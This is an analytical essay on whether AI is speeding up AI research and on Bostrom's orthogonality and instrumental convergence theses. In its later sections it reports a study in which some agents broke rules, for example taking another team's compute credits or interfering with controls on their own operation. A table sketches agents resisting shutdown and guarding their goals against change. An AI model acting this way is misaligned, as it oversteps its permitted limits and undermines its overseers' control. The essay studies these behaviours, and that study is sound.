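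Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor one of METR's own shows a break in trend at the time when loss began to improve faster. It describes a note on this discrepancy in which three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and that gains in this ability can raise test scores with little change in loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

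The abilities of these systems therefore do not fit one scale closely enough for different summary numbers to be interchangeable. Both measures improve over the years, but only the loss shows an acceleration in February 2026. Epoch AI found a similar split around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress sped up on three of four measures but continued at its earlier rate on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions.

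### How the slowest tasks limit a speed-up

AI research consists of many tasks, and AI can speed up some of them much more than others. Suppose AI does a share p of the work s times faster, while people do the rest at the old speed. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the human part and p/s for the AI part, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

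| Share of work AI speeds up (p) | Speed-up if s = 10 | Speed-up if s = 100 | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If humans still do half the work, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace of research. Suppose instead that AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as humans, and that this share grows from zero by ten percentage points a year. Research is then about 9 times as fast after nine years and 100 times as fast after ten. Uneven skills delay the acceleration and then make it steeper, even if no single skill improves suddenly. Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity could take off only if it included whatever the slowest research tasks require.

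OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the same constraint inside the company. Researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and merge it into a main training run. A failure at any stage can hold up the whole process. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Computing power for experiments is also a limit.

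The formula assumes that research needs fixed proportions of each kind of work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers what happens if it doesn't. Anthropic's staff were producing about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Suppose coding had taken half their time. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, they would have no reason to write more than about twice as much code, so the eightfold rise suggests that extra code can partly substitute for other work. Economists often model such substitution by raising each input to a power and multiplying the results. If both powers are one half, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research, compared with at most 2 times under the fixed-proportions formula.

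This inference holds only if the extra code is as valuable as the old. One commenter on Kwa's note describes using AI to test many more product ideas and finding good ones about as often as before. In that case, much of the extra code is for quick tests, and the eightfold figure overstates the gain.

### Evidence from inside the AI companies

OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, are much better at some kinds of research work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often they complete tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Success rates rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to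 four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These numbers come from daily work, not a controlled test. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so a 46% success rate does not mean AI does 46% of the research. Planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output in August, and people continued to set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

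Success rose in both length bands, as it would if some common ability were improving. But the gap between 79% and 25% shows that systems produced by similar training can be strong at one part of research and weak at another, so a common mechanism does not guarantee that abilities can be measured on a single scale.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If writing code takes a fifth of researchers' time, doing it instantly would make research only 1.25 times as fast. The company attributed an unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. But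 in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts come from the company, and outsiders cannot use either to check how much AI contributed.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators had access to internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of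 the current acceleration to AI, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump with Anthropic's Mythos model followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could be consistent with a one-off step, but thinks that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

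Under a rival explanation, AI contributed much less. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and its agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled a year later, perhaps for the same reason. Future scores could help to test this. If the speed-up was a delayed benefit of a new training method, progress should stay steady at the faster rate, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising the rate unless the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the effect.

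If METR is right, AI must already have greatly changed researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

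Under the fixed-proportions formula, AI must cover at least 90% of research labour to produce a tenfold speed-up, however fast it is, and about 91% when s is 100. Coverage that high is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's success rates, though OpenAI and Anthropic have different systems and working methods. Cotra's estimate may be too high, or Anthropic's researchers may have reorganised their work around what AI does well, which the formula doesn't allow for.

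METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, so it provides little evidence about abilities that are harder to test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

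## What orthogonality and instrumental convergence assume about intelligence

The danger from a very capable AI system depends partly on what it tries to do, whether the system takes a week or thirty years to arrive. Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are about what such a system would try to do. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The words "in general" suggest a general capacity, but Bostrom adds that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain, so the definition allows some variation in ability across domains. It also leaves out wisdom and good values, so someone who plans brilliantly for a pointless end counts as intelligent.

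### A search that can serve any goal

The orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. The reasoning behind it is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. That reasoning doesn't require intelligence to lie on a single scale, though drawing it as an axis seems to assume one.

Even a narrow skill can serve different goals. A program that can only plan car journeys might have to choose between a motorway that takes 40 minutes and costs £6 in tolls and back roads that take 70 minutes and cost nothing. The same search picks the motorway if the user wants to save time and the back roads if the user wants to save money. If we replace the intelligence axis in the orthogonality thesis with a list of skills, the thesis becomes the claim that more or less any profile of skills could go with more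 or less any goal.

A system must be able to represent its goal, and Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complex one. When skills are uneven, this limit also applies to systems that excel at something, since a superb route planner with no concept of an animal can't aim to protect otters. The orthogonality thesis also covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals a given kind of training will produce.

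### What an agent must recognise

In the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that because certain subgoals are useful, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Besides a search that can serve any goal, such an agent needs to understand its situation well enough to see that the subgoal would help, and it needs some way to act on it.

Bostrom thinks that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise instrumental reasons. If intelligence is many skills, only some of them help an agent do this. For example, a system can get better at predicting protein shapes without learning that its server is due to be switched off.

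We can compare a chess program, a strong coding agent with poor social judgement, and a broadly capable agent. In this example, each of the two agents is running a job that should finish on Friday.

| System | Staying in operation | Keeping its goals | Gaining resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Has no concept of being switched off | Has no concept of its goal changing | Can win pieces, but has no concept of money or computing power |
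| Coding agent with poor social judgement | Can read that its server closes on Wednesday, and request an extension | Can see that a new instruction file would change its task, and keep a copy of the old one | Can ask for more computing power, but predicts people's reactions badly |
| Broadly capable agent | Can also judge whom to ask and how | Can also understand why people might want the change, and argue against it | Can also earn money and win allies, and weigh the trust it might lose |

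Making the chess program stronger would not move it down the table, because all its extra skill would go into choosing moves. The coding agent still has a reason to want more computing power despite its poor social judgement, but that judgement affects how it tries to get it. It might use up a budget that a colleague needed, without foreseeing that the colleague would complain and its job would be ended. The broadly capable agent would foresee the complaint and might decide to manage with less. An agent with broader abilities therefore sees more useful subgoals but also more of the drawbacks of pursuing them, so agents don't necessarily pursue them more as they become more capable.

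Bostrom recognises that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little reason to use resources to make itself more intelligent, and that a program that can copy itself may not care about any one copy. But he argues that even a modest goal can create an endless demand for resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking its count. Suppose the chance of a miscount is 1% after one check and each further check cuts it tenfold. The second check reduces the chance by 0.9 percentage points, the third by 0.09 and the fourth by 0.009. If checking uses no resources, the agent never has a reason to stop, but if each check uses resources the agent values at 0.01 points, it stops after three.

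### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it as follows:

- Singularity claim: AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: intelligence, however great, is compatible with any goal.
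- Conclusion: a superintelligent AI might bring about human extinction.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" argues that the two premises used to show that AI is an existential risk concern different kinds of intelligence. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, meaning abilities like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises when read this way, but argue that the conclusion then doesn't follow from them.

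They then try using one sense of "intelligence" in both premises. They think orthogonality becomes doubtful if that sense is general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a system that exceeds us in virtually every domain should be able to do so too. With instrumental intelligence, the doubtful premise is instead the singularity claim. A program can play Go far better than any person without posing a threat, because it evaluates only positions on the board.

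To become dangerous, the Go program would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system capable of that thought could not also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, because every aspect of intelligence he can think of serves some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would have to judge the alternatives by its present goal, because it has no other standard. An agent that wants paperclips would usually reject a switch to nature conservation, because the switch would not lead to more paperclips.

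An agent sometimes has reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip-maximizing agent takes up conservation instead, and offers a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The agent would then change its goal because more paperclips would exist if it did.

Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that some things matter more than Go. But if "matter" means "help to win at Go", that claim is false, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims. He grants that this defence of orthogonality fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions.

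Häggström has the better argument about breadth. A broadly skilled agent must be able to understand moral arguments and predict what would follow from changing its goals, but it need not be inclined to change them, just as a historian can understand a religion thoroughly without converting to it. Müller and Cannon are right that the threat requires much more than skill at Go. The Go program lacks knowledge of the world outside the game, but an agent could have that knowledge and still keep its final goal fixed. The argument can therefore use a broad form of instrumental intelligence in both premises. It does not require a single scale of intelligence, since Häggström himself calls intelligence multidimensional.

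His reply works less well for an agent whose goal is vague. If a hospital tells an agent to look after its patients, the agent has to decide what that involves. As it learns more about people, it might come to value their independence as well as their freedom from pain. Broader understanding could change such an agent's aims without any threat or bribe, though not necessarily for the better.

### One goal-pursuing engine or many services

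In 2023 the entrepreneur Liron Shapira proposed the term "goal-complete" for an AI with this kind of broad instrumental ability, meaning that it can take any goal as input and effectively steer the future towards it. Shapira modelled the term on Turing-completeness, the ability of a machine to carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

Shapira expects AI to move from systems for particular jobs to an engine that can pursue any goal, just as electronics became more general. In the 1970s, engineers built the arcade game Breakout from circuits designed for that game alone, but today even an electric toothbrush contains a general-purpose chip running software. Like Yudkowsky, Shapira expects a single design to work across very different fields.

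Critics object that goal-completeness lacks a comparably exact definition. A machine either can or can't reproduce the computations of every other machine, but there is no agreed threshold for steering the future "effectively". In a small world with no irreversible mistakes, a program that acts at random will eventually reach any achievable goal. Shapira treats this as a degenerate case and says he means systems that do much better than chance across a very broad range of goals, as people do. But that makes goal-completeness a matter of degree, and the degree can vary by field, so an agent might be excellent at software and hopeless at diplomacy.

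Another objection appeals to "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method beats blind search when averaged over all possible objectives. This objection is weaker, because the theorems concern a search that doesn't know the objective in advance. Suppose each of three buttons produces a different outcome, and a goal is any set of acceptable outcomes. There are then eight possible goals. Averaged over these goals, pressing a button at random succeeds half the time. An agent that knows the goal and what each button does succeeds for seven of the eight, and fails only when no outcome is acceptable.

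The history of chips also gives Shapira less support than he needs. One kind of chip can run both a toothbrush and a game, but engineers still write a separate program for each. AI could likewise use one mechanism for everything and still consist of many products, each with a limited job.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) develops this alternative, arguing that writers on superintelligence usually imagine a mind pursuing its own goals, whereas actual AI systems perform tasks for people. Shah (2019) summarises the proposal as a large and growing collection of services for bounded tasks, such as translating a document or diagnosing an illness. Research and development also consists of tasks, so services could automate it and recursively improve AI without a single agent that redesigns itself. Drexler's slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019)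 equate the automated development of new services with general intelligence. If no existing service could design a bridge, other services would develop a new service that could.

Such a collection could surpass people in almost every domain without containing any agent that pursues one goal for years. The orthogonality thesis would still be true, but the convergence thesis would apply to little in the collection. For example, a translation service whose task ends with the document has no reason to secure electricity for the next day. Drexler accepts agents as one kind of service among others. A customer who wants an AI to run a business for a year is asking for an agent, and companies already sell agents that work for hours. His proposal undermines the claim that broad capability requires a single goal-directed agent, but people may build such agents anyway.

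### What the power-seeking theorems assume

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of instrumental convergence. It models the world as a finite Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

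An agent is at a fork where the left path leads to one place it can settle and the right path leads to a junction with three. The rewards of the four places are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the best of the four, so it goes right with probability 3/4. With a thousand places on the right, the probability is 1,000/1,001.

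The general proof uses symmetry. If a reward function makes the dead end best, swapping the dead end's reward with that of a place on the right gives a function that makes going right best. Because there are more places on the right, more functions favour going right than favour the dead end. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Dying immediately leads to one "game over" state, while surviving keeps thousands of other states available, so most reward functions favour survival.

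They define the power of a state s as the average reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from it:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the dead end has a power of 1/2 and the junction 3/4, which is the expected highest of three draws.

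These theorems assume an agent that chooses optimally in a given environment, which leaves no room for uneven skills. They don't treat intelligence as a quantity. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) weakens the assumption of optimality. The decision-maker need not be optimal, as long as changing some parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others.

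In the fork example, random mistakes leave the agent's tendency to go right intact, but a gap in its knowledge can remove it. An agent that picks a final state at random 40% of the time, and the best one otherwise, still goes right three times out of four. An agent that knows about only one of the three places on the right sees one option on each side, so it goes right only half the time.

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, criticises the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. He also allows that an agent may care about how an outcome comes about. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi might not want to stop calculating in order to acquire more computers.

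Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, each act is equally likely to be the more rational. But he finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The third agrees with the fork example. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources, since staying alive may or may not keep more choices open. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

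Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but suspects that the claim may have limited predictive value. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. Developers also don't choose goals at random and, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, usually try to specify a good reward function. The share of possible goals that favour power therefore isn't the probability that a real system will seek it.

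### Convergent subgoals in current models

If models pursued convergent subgoals more as a single level of intelligence rose, training that improves reasoning should make them pursue those subgoals more. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026). They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released versions from many stages of training, and gave 16 of those versions the same 76 prompts. Another model judged whether each answer contained reasoning associated with convergent subgoals.

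The rate was 25.0% (19 of 76 answers) after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% (29 of 76) after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1% (35 of 76) early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code, then fell to 11.8% (9 of 76) by the end.

The result counts against a steady rise, but the measurement is rough. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also capped the length of responses, which could have cut off more of the reasoning in later versions if training made it longer. The test also covers only a model's written responses, so it doesn't measure how the model acts.

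*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models acted in seven office-like computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a useful shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, which it could cover with another team's credits. Some other shortcuts interfered with controls on the agent's own operation. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

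The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these, each taking it in about 17% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 runs. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain this pattern, because the models completed almost 99% of the tasks when the official route was open. Training or attitudes to rules probably matter more.

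Usefulness still had a clear effect. Blocking the official route raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless reduced the rate from about 8% to about 0.5%. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both found that the official route was blocked. GLM-5.1 then broke the rules by taking 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

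This is evidence that some models take forbidden steps because those steps help with an assigned task. It is weaker evidence for convergence, which requires agents with many different final goals to pursue the same subgoal. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also counted some shortcuts that aren't standard convergent subgoals, and found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. Their tasks were short, so an agent had little to gain from securing its survival or stockpiling resources.
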